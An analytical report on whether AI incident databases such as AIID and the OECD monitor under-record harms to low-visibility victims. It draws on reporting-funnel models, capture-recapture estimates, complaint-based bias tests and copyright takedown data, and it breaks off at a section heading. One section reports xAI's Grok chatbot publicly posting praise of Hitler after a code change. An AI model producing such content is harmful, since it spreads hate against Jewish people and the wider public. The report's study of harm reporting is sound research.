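# Whether Incident Reporting for AI Harms Systematically Misses Low-Visibility Victims

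## How an AI harm becomes a recorded incident

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in actual harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a transcription tool falsely recording a drug habit in a patient's file. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine became safer partly because people in those fields report accidents and study the reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has no such system yet. The public learns about AI harm mostly from catalogues that draw on news stories, so a person whose injury never makes the news may be missing from them. Some omissions are inevitable in any such record, but these may follow a pattern that leaves out some groups of people more than others.

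The two most important catalogues are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIID is a public archive to which contributors submit news articles, court filings and similar documents. Human editors group these into numbered incidents, and the numbering on the AIID home page had reached 1,697 by September 2026. AIM belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and uses language models to sort items from a news feed.

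The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor count slightly different things as incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of "incident" as of July 2025. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. AIID's editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or damage to property,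 communities or the environment. If such harm could plausibly follow but has not, the OECD uses the term "AI hazard", for which AIID's nearest equivalent is an "issue". For example, if a bank clerk stops a customer from wiring money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, AIID's editors would file that as a near harm, and therefore an incident, but under the OECD's wording it looks more like a hazard.

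### The reporting funnel

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into an incident database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody could notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
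6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

A harm's capture probability is its chance of getting through all six steps. Because a harm has to pass every step, modest disadvantages multiply. In an invented example, nine in ten cases of one kind of harm survive each step, compared with five in ten of another. About 53 per cent of the first kind reach the database but fewer than 2 per cent of the second, although the survival rates at each step differ by less than a factor of two. Mengesha and colleagues do not measure the loss at any step, so the funnel shows where to look for missing harms but not how many are missing.

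A hypothetical loan refusal can illustrate how this process handles an ordinary harm. A lender's model turns down a woman's application, and the lender follows the practices that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged against Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest's model used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. According to the office, this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

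A rejected applicant knows that the lender refused her, but she cannot see the harm from her own case because it is a difference in approval rates between groups. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes such effects as "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Earnest had the data to see the difference, but the office alleged that it never tested its models for disparate impact. Quite possibly nobody had noticed the harm, and most such harms would go unrecorded because being noticed is the first filter.

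A rejected loan applicant who suspects unfair treatment would still have to guess that the lender used a model and that her college had counted against her. The refusal letter ought to help, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's office alleged that Earnest's letters were inaccurate and kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. The lender's file on her records a decision, but it shows a harm only when somebody compares it with thousands of others. That comparison may never happen if the lender retires the model first, and a lender that did make it would have good reason to keep the result private.

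The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office used its powers under consumer protection law to investigate Earnest's underwriting, which took the case through detection, attribution, recording and disclosure more or less at once. The case settled in July 2025. Earnest had used AI-based underwriting models since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), though the allegations do not necessarily cover that whole period.

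Even a case with a press release must pass two filters before it becomes a recorded incident. First, somebody has to submit it to AIID, or a news outlet has to cover it so that AIM can find it. This can be slow for reasons unrelated to the victim. In September 2026, AIID's home page listed among its latest reports an October 2022 Kansas television story about a police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Second, the case has to be in scope. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a bare statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident until somebody can identify the underlying events. A bounded deployment with traceable decisions can qualify as an incident, so an editor could probably admit the Earnest case. The same disparity in an academic paper that names no lender would not qualify.

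That preference for events is deliberate. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their own definition "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, when explaining why a backlog of unadmitted material had built up in AIID's review queue. The preference is reasonable, since a catalogue of general complaints about AI would be of little use to an engineer trying to prevent a specific failure from recurring. But it disadvantages people whose injuries cannot be tied to a particular date.

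Other harms can be less likely to be recorded than the Earnest case. Mengesha and colleagues rank bias cases that reach litigation in the middle for likelihood of inclusion. Their low-likelihood example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the operator replaces the system before anyone has named the pattern.

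The shocking chatbot is at the top of the same ranking, and a real case occurred in the same week as the Earnest settlement. Late on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, changed the code behind Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. Grok then began posting praise of Hitler under its own name. According to the company's account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, staff saw the unwanted replies the next morning, and the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

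Grok's antisemitic posts on X passed easily through every filter. They were public and appeared under Grok's own name, so anybody could detect the harm and attribute it to the AI system. Users and newsrooms kept copies of posts that xAI deleted, and X users and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, complained the same day. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* has 34 reports, including articles from Reuters, the BBC and the *New York Times*, and is tagged "Responded". AIM's entry, the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), gathers dozens more. The language models that sort AIM's news even labelled an article about Grok mistaking a clip from *The Hunger Games* for a different film as an incident.

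A harm can be recorded even when its victims are diffuse. AIID lists those harmed by Grok as users of X, the Jewish community and the general public. The Grok case did, however, involve an identifiable event, with a time, a culprit and a screenshot, all of which the loan applicant's case lacks. The two cases differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot establish whether publicity or gravity explains the different outcomes.

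### Copyright takedown as a comparison

Nobody keeps a full log of complaints about AI harm and what became of them. Copyright law has produced something close to one. Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a platform escapes damages for what its users upload if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. This is notice and takedown, and the complaint is a DMCA notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the notice must contain, in substance:

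- the signature of the copyright owner or an authorised agent;
- the work that the sender believes somebody has copied, or a representative list if there are several on one site;
- the offending material, with enough information for the platform to find it;
- the sender's contact details;
- a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

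The platform then removes the material and tells the uploader, who may send a counter-notice claiming the removal was a mistake. After a valid counter-notice, the platform must restore the material within ten to fourteen business days, unless the sender of the original notice goes to court. No platform has to follow this process, but platforms do because it protects them from liability.

Takedown notices are a useful comparison because of their scale. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample from more than 100 million notices sent within six months and checked whether each was valid on its face. A surprisingly high share were not. Researchers can also compare ways of handling complaints, since many platforms process a small number of notices by hand while some of the largest rely on automated systems. No collection of AI incidents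 allows comparable research.

The lesson applies only in part to AI incident databases. A successful takedown removes the material complained of, but an entry in AIID or AIM by itself changes nothing for the victim. The woman who applied for a loan still doesn't have one. The benefits of an entry are indirect and mostly go to other people. Wei and Heim list preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers price risks. A takedown log also begins at the fourth filter, with someone who has already found the harm, blamed the right party and written it down. Copyright owners are unusually well placed to do that because they know what they own and can use software to look for copies, while the loan applicant has nothing to search for.

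The DMCA's copyright takedown procedure also excludes some victims. Only the owner of a work or the owner's agent may send a notice, and the owner of a photograph is normally whoever took it. A woman whose former partner took an intimate picture of her and posted it therefore cannot use the DMCA to get it removed, as the Copyright Office explains, even though she may well have the most at stake. State privacy law or the site's own rules may help her.

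### The kinds of low-visibility victim

People go missing from the record for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some victims don't know they were harmed. AIID's Incident 1695 concerns Rebecca Green, an Australian patient. An AI transcription tool reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to her medical record. Green found out, and a broadcaster ran the story. A patient who never opens a file containing the same error would not know to report it, however simple the reporting form. Other victims know that something went wrong but don't connect it with AI. A borrower refused a loan by an AI system, for example, may blame her income or a hostile clerk. Better refusal letters might help her, but the patient needs somebody else to check the file.

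A third group of victims could report the harm but don't, because of shame, fear or expense. Victims of sexual deepfakes are an obvious example. In September 2026, police in Vero Beach, Florida, arrested a man on suspicion of making and distributing AI-generated sexual images of women. AIID's entry concerns one victim, a former neighbour, but police feared there were more. Any other victims may not know the images exist, or may not want anyone else to find out about them.

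Some people report a harm, but their report never becomes a recorded incident. A company may send only a form reply, or an editor may find too little evidence. Atherton and McGregor rank the sources for a new AIID record, with official documents first and independent reporting second. A first-hand social media post ranks near the bottom, and is acceptable when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. This is sensible archival practice, but it means that a victim whose case no journalist or official has taken up starts with some of the weakest evidence.

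The last kind of victim is one of very many people who are each harmed only slightly. They might pay a few dollars too much on each purchase, or miss a job advertisement that the system showed to somebody else. No single victim has a good reason to complain, even if the total harm is large. AIID's rules exclude ordinary friction, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to accept scale as a substitute for harm. That warning makes sense for the service outages they have in mind, but the harm from overcharging lies mostly in its scale.

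One person can belong to several of these groups or move between them. A borrower who reads about the Earnest settlement is no longer unaware of the harm, but may be unable to afford to do anything about it.

### Three claims to test

"Systematically misses" is too loose to check as it stands. It contains at least three claims:

1. Low-visibility victims enter the record less often than visible victims with equally serious harm.
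2. When they do complain, they wait longer for a response.
3. The response is wrong more often.

The first claim is difficult to establish because it concerns "equally serious" harms. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that AIID may under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that occurs through routine administration. But if more serious harms also attract more journalists, part of the gap would only reflect severity, and a database that concentrated on the worst cases might be working as intended. Supporting the claim requires comparing cases of similar severity, or an outside estimate of how many harms occurred.

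The second depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the complaint makes the system look better than it is, because it leaves out everyone who never complains. Starting from the injury would include them, but hardly anyone knows that date for a harm like biased lending.

A platform or company can reject a valid complaint, or it can act on a bad one and remove a lawful post, which makes the person who posted it a victim too. Takedown logs are good for finding wrongful removals, but they can reveal wrongly rejected complaints only if someone has kept the complaints that were rejected.

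Some of these claims can also be true while others are false. A complaints desk might answer everyone who writes to it quickly and correctly, even though nine in ten of the people harmed never write. Copyright records can therefore provide evidence about speed and error but little about the first claim, which needs evidence from outside the log.

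## How selective reporting distorts counts, and how missing cases can be estimated

If a database holds more incidents of one kind than of another, the reason may be more harm, more use or better reporting. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes all three. In symbols, the expected number of recorded incidents is

R = E × h × c

where E is exposure (the number of uses, people or conversations in which the harm could have happened), h is the harm rate per unit of exposure, and c is the capture probability. The capture probability is itself the product of the six steps of the reporting funnel:

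c = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the share of harms that somebody detects, p₂ is the share of detected harms that somebody attributes to AI, and so on. Each share is calculated only from the harms that passed the previous step, so their product is exact even if the steps influence one another.

A database shows only R. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI also has an enormous number of users, and journalists follow it closely, so the count doesn't show that its products are unusually dangerous. *Whose Risks Count?* acknowledges that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

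Dividing reported incidents (R) by use (E) adjusts for how much a product is used but leaves h × c, so a lower ratio could mean either that the product is safer or that its victims complain less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) plots the ratio of an incident index to a usage index for insurers and discusses the biases of both.

### A small disadvantage at every step

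As an example with invented numbers, suppose two groups, A and B, each use an AI system a million times and one use in a hundred causes harm, so each group suffers 10,000 harms of equal severity. At every step of the funnel, a harm to group B is a quarter less likely than a harm to group A to pass to the next step.

| Step | A: share surviving | A: harms left | B: share surviving | B: harms left |
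|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | – | 10,000 | – | 10,000 |
| Detection | 0.8 | 8,000 | 0.6 | 6,000 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 6,400 | 0.6 | 3,600 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 5,120 | 0.6 | 2,160 |
| Disclosure | 0.4 | 2,048 | 0.3 | 648 |
| Capture | 0.4 | 819 | 0.3 | 194 |
| Scope | 0.8 | 655 | 0.6 | 117 |

The database contains 5.6 times as many incidents for group A, although the two groups suffered equally. Group B could suffer twice as much harm as group A and still look much safer, with 233 entries against 655. Group B would have to suffer more than 5.6 times as much harm as group A before it appeared worse off in the database.

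Fixing a single step has a limited effect. For example, if better refusal letters raised group B's attribution rate to match group A's, group B's entries would rise only from 117 to 156.

### Trends and comparisons

A biased record can still show a trend correctly. If group B's capture probability stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels:

R₂ / R₁ = (E₂ × h₂ × c) / (E₁ × h₁ × c) = (E₂ × h₂) / (E₁ × h₁)

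If harm to group B rises by half, its entries also rise by half, from 117 to 175. Mengesha and colleagues use this proportionality to compare two periods instead of trusting either period's total, assuming that the way of measuring stays fixed.

Nothing cancels in a comparison between groups, because each group has its own capture probability:

R_A / R_B = (E_A × h_A) / (E_B × h_B) × (c_A / c_B)

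The last factor is the 5.6 in the example. It would not shrink even if the database were ten times the size, as long as the reports were collected in the same way.

Even a trend within one group is reliable only if reporting stayed constant, which is a strong assumption for AI in the past few years. Suppose that harm to group B doesn't change, but people become better at recognising the part AI played, and the group's attribution rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Its entries rise from 117 to 175, just as they did when harm rose by half.

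Adding the groups together can also hide a large increase in harm. Suppose that harm to group A falls by a tenth and harm to group B doubles, while reporting rates stay the same. True harm rises by 45 per cent, from 20,000 to 29,000, but the database's total rises by less than 7 per cent, from 772 to 823, because most of its entries concern group A.

### Whether attention matters apart from severity

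The model allows capture probability to depend on publicity, but it isn't evidence that publicity has this effect. Testing for the effect is difficult because serious harms attract both journalists and officials, so coverage and official response would be correlated even if coverage didn't influence officials.

The clearest evidence comes from US disaster relief. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. US network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, the networks had covered a storm in India that killed 250 people and affected 40,000. Two days later, the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released American aid.

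Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent of them, and the networks' evening news covered about 10 per cent. To separate the effect of media attention from that of severity, the study used the Olympic Games and "news pressure" as sources of competition for airtime that were unrelated to the victims' needs. News pressure was the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

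Eisensee and Strömberg found that when news pressure rose by 2.4 minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to get relief. To be equally likely to get relief, it had to cause three times the casualties of a disaster at an ordinary time. A disaster at the time of highest news pressure needed about six times as many as one at the time of lowest pressure.

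Busy news periods may also distract officials directly, regardless of what television covers. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by removing the four summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also dropped the third of each year's disasters that occurred when news pressure was highest. The estimated effect of news on relief barely changed, though some of the underlying estimates lost statistical significance with less data.

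Coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points on average, but by around 70 points for disasters that were borderline newsworthy (an imprecise estimate, with a standard error of 25 points). The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to bring relief regardless of coverage, and many small disasters would not have brought relief even if they had been covered. If AI harms follow the same pattern, publicity would matter little for a fatal crash and a great deal for something like a wrongly stopped benefit payment.

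The study measured who received American aid rather than whose harm was recorded, so it is only indirect evidence about AI incident databases. But a database that takes its cases from news articles depends more heavily on the news than aid decisions do. An ambassador in Delhi could learn of a storm without American television, while such a database has no other source.

### The case for salience

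Much of this selectivity may be harmless if more severe harms get more attention. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage of a disaster was strongly related to the number of deaths. Eisensee and Strömberg found a similar pattern on American television, where a tenfold rise in deaths raised the chances of both coverage and relief by about ten percentage points.

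There is also a good argument for prioritizing complaints by severity. A regulator with ten investigators cannot look into every complaint, and if the most serious harms attract the most reports, assigning investigators by the number of reports will be roughly right.

News coverage tracks severity much better within one kind of harm than across kinds. Fetzer and Garg found coverage heavily skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires and away from floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage must kill about 39,000 people to have the same chance of American coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one. Television also responded weakly to harm short of death. A tenfold rise in the number of people affected raised the chance of relief by about ten percentage points but the chance of coverage by only three. This suggests that AI harms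 such as biased lending may get little coverage, because they are slow, seldom fatal and hard to film.

### Duplicate reports

New Yorkers can use a city complaint line to report fallen branches, damaged street trees and lifted pavements to the parks department. Researchers can use these reports to study severity and unequal reporting together. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them, and the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which.

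Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this with duplicates. The first report establishes that a problem exists. Any further reports, up to the time when an inspector arrives, show how readily people in that place report a problem that is certainly there. The reporting rate is

λ = further reports ÷ total time between first report and inspection

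If reports about a problem arrive independently at a steady rate λ, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ. So the method estimates how long a problem went unreported, even though nobody recorded when it began.

In a hypothetical case, two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported branches, and inspectors arrive an average of ten days after the first report, which gives 1,000 branch-days of observation in each neighbourhood. Residents of the first neighbourhood send 200 further reports in that time, or 0.2 per branch per day, so it typically takes 5 days for a branch there to be reported at all. Residents of the second send 50, or 0.05 per branch per day, so it typically takes 20 days.

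The same rates give the number of branches that nobody reported. The chance that a branch goes unreported for T days is e^(−λT). If someone clears unreported branches after 30 days, that chance is about 0.2 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 22 per cent in the second. The second neighbourhood's 100 reported branches therefore imply about 29 more that nobody reported.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from 2017 to 2020. Residents reported hazards at about 3.3 times the rate of illegal damage to trees, which supports the idea that salience follows severity. They also reported the same kind of problem at different speeds in different places. A hazardous tree waited an estimated 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less risky root or pavement problem, the waits were 111 and 221 days. The type of problem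 mattered far more than the borough, but for problems of the same type and risk, Queens still waited twice as long. (Root problems are also often underground, so part of their long delay reflects how hard they are to see.)

In New York, reporting rates were higher in denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods and in those with more college graduates. Each association was modest; for example, a one-standard-deviation rise in the white share of the population went with a reporting rate about 6 per cent higher. Still, some neighbourhoods reported problems about three times as fast as others. In Chicago, where Liu and colleagues analysed more than 900,000 requests, residents also reported urgent problems faster, but some of the demographic associations differed from New York's.

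People took about as long to report problems as the city took to respond. For the highest-risk tree problems, the time from occurrence to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. An analysis that measured time only from the complaint would have missed part of that difference.

Few AI harms suit this method, because it needs several people to encounter the same problem and report it separately. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in a flat, and a refused loan is even more private, since only the applicant receives the letter. Press reports of publicly visible failures make poor duplicates because they are not independent. AIID's 34 reports on Grok's antisemitic posts, for example, came from outlets that read one another. Complaints from separate users about the same software fault would work better, and Liu and colleagues suggest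 bug reports as a possible use.

The method works even if some residents never report anything, as long as others who pass by the problem do report it. But it assumes that unreported problems resemble reported ones of the same type in the same area. A problem that no one would ever report generates no reports, so it has no effect on the estimate.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and taking another. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of victims. If the lists hold n₁ and n₂ people, with m on both, then m/n₂ estimates the share of all victims that the first list found. That share is also n₁/N, where N is the unknown total. Setting the two equal gives

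N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues used this method in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (2017) to estimate how many people US police killed in 2015. They compared The Counted, a database that the *Guardian* compiled from news reports, with the official register of deaths, which relies on death certificates. After adjustments to make the definitions match, The Counted had 1,086 deaths and the register 523, with 487 on both. The formula gives 1,086 × 523 / 487, or about 1,166 deaths, including 44 on neither list.

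The Counted, a record built on news reports, included an estimated 93 per cent of police-related deaths, while the official register included only 45 per cent. Most of the register's omissions arose because a coroner or medical examiner had not mentioned the police on the death certificate. These cases failed at the attribution stage of the funnel, since the state recorded the death but did not link it to the police. The odds that the register omitted a death were about ten times higher in the poorest fifth of counties than in the richest, and 68 times higher for deaths that did not involve a firearm than for those that did. Feldman and colleagues found no difference by race or ethnicity. They could not examine which kinds of death The Counted itself had missed.

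AI incident databases are unlikely to capture cases as completely as databases of police killings do. A police killing leaves a body and a scene, and the agency involved often issues a statement. A person refused credit by a biased model gets a letter that may not mention AI.

#### When two lists miss the same people

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a victim on one list is no more or less likely than any other victim to be on the other. Lists that draw on the news violate this assumption because they find the same conspicuous cases, which makes the overlap m too large and N too small.

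An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 10,000 harms, 1,000 conspicuous and 9,000 obscure, and each of two databases records 60 per cent of the conspicuous harms and 2 per cent of the obscure ones. Each then holds 600 + 180 = 780 cases. About 360 conspicuous cases and 4 obscure ones appear in both, so m is 364. The formula gives 780 × 780 / 364, or roughly 1,670 harms, about a sixth of the true total. If the databases recorded no obscure harms, the estimate would be 1,000, the number of conspicuous harms.

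In this example neither database copied from the other, but the difference in visibility was enough to make them dependent. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, describe both causes of dependence, shared sources and what they call "high social visibility". They re-examined a government estimate that US police had killed 7,427 people over eight years, including 2,103 who were missing from both lists used to make the estimate. For one of those lists, 26 of the 50 states relied solely on public media to find the deaths.

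Researchers cannot measure the dependence between two lists from those lists alone. Lum and Ball therefore used records of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where at least three lists were available. Between 68 and 93 per cent of the pairs of lists in each country were positively dependent. Applying similar levels of dependence to the American lists raised the estimated total to about 10,000 deaths, and the estimated share missing from both lists from 28 to 47 per cent.

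If the lists are independent, the estimated number of missing cases is the number only on the first list times the number only on the second, divided by m. To adjust for dependence, one multiplies this estimate by the odds ratio, which measures how much being on one list raises the odds of being on the other. The adjustment changes the total most when both lists miss many cases. An odds ratio of about 2.4 is enough to raise Lum and Ball's total to 10,000. The same ratio would raise Feldman and colleagues' missing deaths from 44 to about 106, but their total by only 5 per cent, because The Counted already included nearly all the deaths.

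Lum and Ball's adjusted figure averages 1,250 deaths a year (Feldman et al., *Correction*, 2017), somewhat above Feldman's 1,166. The two estimates cover different years, and Lum and Ball's excludes agencies that reported nothing, so their closeness is only mildly reassuring.

#### Estimating AI harm from two databases

The formula could be applied to AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, because both are public and cover much the same ground, but that similarity is also a problem. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so their overlap would mostly reflect which incidents newspapers choose to cover.

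The estimate would not be a safe minimum. AIM groups news in a rolling four-day window, which can split one event into several entries. If a researcher fails to match those entries with AIID's single entry, n₂ rises while m does not, and the estimate goes up. Dependence would lower it, and there would be no way of knowing which effect was larger.

Having three or more lists helps because researchers can then estimate the dependence between pairs of lists. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which published Lum and Ball's work, generally uses at least three, according to its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*. But a third database built from news reports would add little, because all three would miss the same victims. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), treating everyone as equally easy to find when some people are harder to find can bias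 the total "in arbitrary ways".

A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity. For example, an auditor could draw a random sample of medical files and check each for errors by an AI transcription tool. Every harmed patient would have the same chance of entering that list, so the two lists would be independent by design. The share of the auditor's cases that AIID already held would then estimate AIID's capture probability for that harm, however biased AIID was. If AIID held almost none of them, the estimate would be very uncertain, but the small overlap would still be informative.

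Capture-recapture assumes that someone missing from one list is as likely as anyone else to appear on the other. Its estimated total leaves out people who never report if they have no chance of entering either list.

### Testing individual reports for group harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use complaints to find out whether a system, such as a lender's model, treats some groups of people worse than others. The method needs a database about that one system, open to reports from anyone who had a bad experience with it, rather than a catalogue of notable events such as AIID. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes a related argument about AI systems after release, that individual reports bring harms to light and aggregating the reports makes it possible to act on those harms.

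Such a database would remove one obstacle for the loan applicant, because she could report that the lender had refused her without knowing that a model had penalised her college. The pattern would emerge from the combined reports.

The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who used the system. A group that makes up 10 per cent of applicants and 20 per cent of complaints is overrepresented by a factor of two. Dai and colleagues test whether this factor exceeds a chosen threshold, β. They test many groups at once and update the test with every new report, so it can flag a group as soon as there is enough evidence.

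One version of the test imagines a gambler who starts with a separate dollar for each group and bets it that the group's overrepresentation exceeds β. Each report from the group increases the money, and each report from anyone else reduces it. The gambler cannot expect to gain unless the group's overrepresentation exceeds β, so a large gain is evidence that it does. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its dollar has grown to $290.

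A group can be overrepresented in the reports without suffering more harm, because some groups may complain more readily. Dai and colleagues account for this using the ratio of reports to harms. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average, then its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and no group's ratio is more than 25 per cent above the average (b = 1.25), the group's members suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

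They first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran the betting test on the reports in the order US authorities had received them, with β set to 2, and it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later research confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for, although case studies had already raised suspicions in early 2021.

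A second trial used real US mortgage applications from 2019 to simulate complaints from 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. If every refused applicant complained and β was 1.2, the betting test first raised an alarm after 519 reports on average. Members of the groups it flagged were about 1.65 times as likely as the average applicant to have been refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. At a β of 1.8, the first alarm took nearly 10,000 reports.

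In some of the mortgage trial's simulations, people with healthier finances were more likely to complain, and in others they were less likely. But no simulation made one race or age group more reluctant to complain than another with the same finances, so the trial leaves out the problem that matters most for low-visibility victims.

Suppose that groups A and B are equal in size, that group B suffers twice as much harm, and that both report at the rates in the table, so that group A files 655 reports and group B files 233. Group A then makes up half of the users but files 74 per cent of the reports, almost 1.5 times its share of users. With enough reports, the test would flag group A. An analyst who assumed a b of 1.25 would conclude that group A's risk was at least 1.18 times the average, when it is actually two-thirds of the average. The error comes from the assumed b, since the formula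 gives two-thirds with the correct value of 2.2.

The test therefore works even if most victims never report, as long as silence is not much more common in some groups than in others. The reports cannot show whether this condition holds, so b has to come from another source. That could be a survey asking refused applicants whether they had complained, or the lender's records, although anyone with those records could compare the refusal rates directly and would hardly need the complaints.

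## What copyright takedown records show about speed, error and abuse

The record of copyright complaints is far larger than any that has been assembled for AI harm, but it started small. Google received 734 takedown notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to a study by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter, summarised in Erickson and Kretschmer's review of research on notice and takedown. In those years people wrote and read nearly every notice themselves. Film studios, record companies and the firms they hire then began using software that searches the web for titles and artists' names and sends notices about the matches.

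A notice can now list thousands of web addresses, and researchers count each address as a separate request. Urban and colleagues found 108 million requests in 288,675 notices from May to October 2013, which they obtained from Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of notices. Google Search alone processed more than five billion requests in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”* on TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright disputes. The search engine Bing received requests covering 255 million addresses in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*.

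YouTube handles most copyright claims without notices. Its Content ID system compares uploads with reference files from copyright owners. The system produced 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Owners chose to collect the video's advertising revenue for over 90 per cent of these claims, so most claims do not remove anything.

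These totals don't measure how many people were wronged, because one pirated film may appear at hundreds of addresses and each produces a request. About 35 per cent of the addresses that senders reported to Google in 2025 were not in its search index, partly because senders use software to predict which addresses pirate sites will use next.

### Who files

A few companies send most of the requests. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, sent Google about 3.2 billion in 2025, almost two-thirds of the total. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) reports that agents rather than copyright owners sent 91.8 per cent of requests in the 2013 sample that Urban and colleagues examined. According to Erickson and Kretschmer, Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren (2018) found that a single sender issued 65 per cent of the notices in their sample.

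On YouTube, 4,454 copyright owners used Content ID in 2025 and accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions, an average of about 560,000 claims each. Another 295,531 claimants used the public webform, which is open to any copyright owner seeking a removal and has more claimants than any other tool. TorrentFreak's figures imply about 2.7 million webform removals, or nine per claimant, which is only about a tenth of one per cent of all actions.

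Individuals' share of the copyright takedown notices sent to Google's search service fell even as they sent far more of them. They sent 92 between 2002 and 2005, around 18 per cent of the total, and 9,425 in 2012, only 2 per cent of the total. Their share of requests in 2012 was even smaller, at 0.2 per cent, because companies put so many requests in each notice. A random sample of 1,000 requests from that year would be expected to include about two from individuals.

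As with copyright takedown notices, most reports to an AI incident database open to everyone might come from organisations that search systematically for one kind of harm. The database's totals would then mainly reflect what those organisations look for.

### How many notices are wrong

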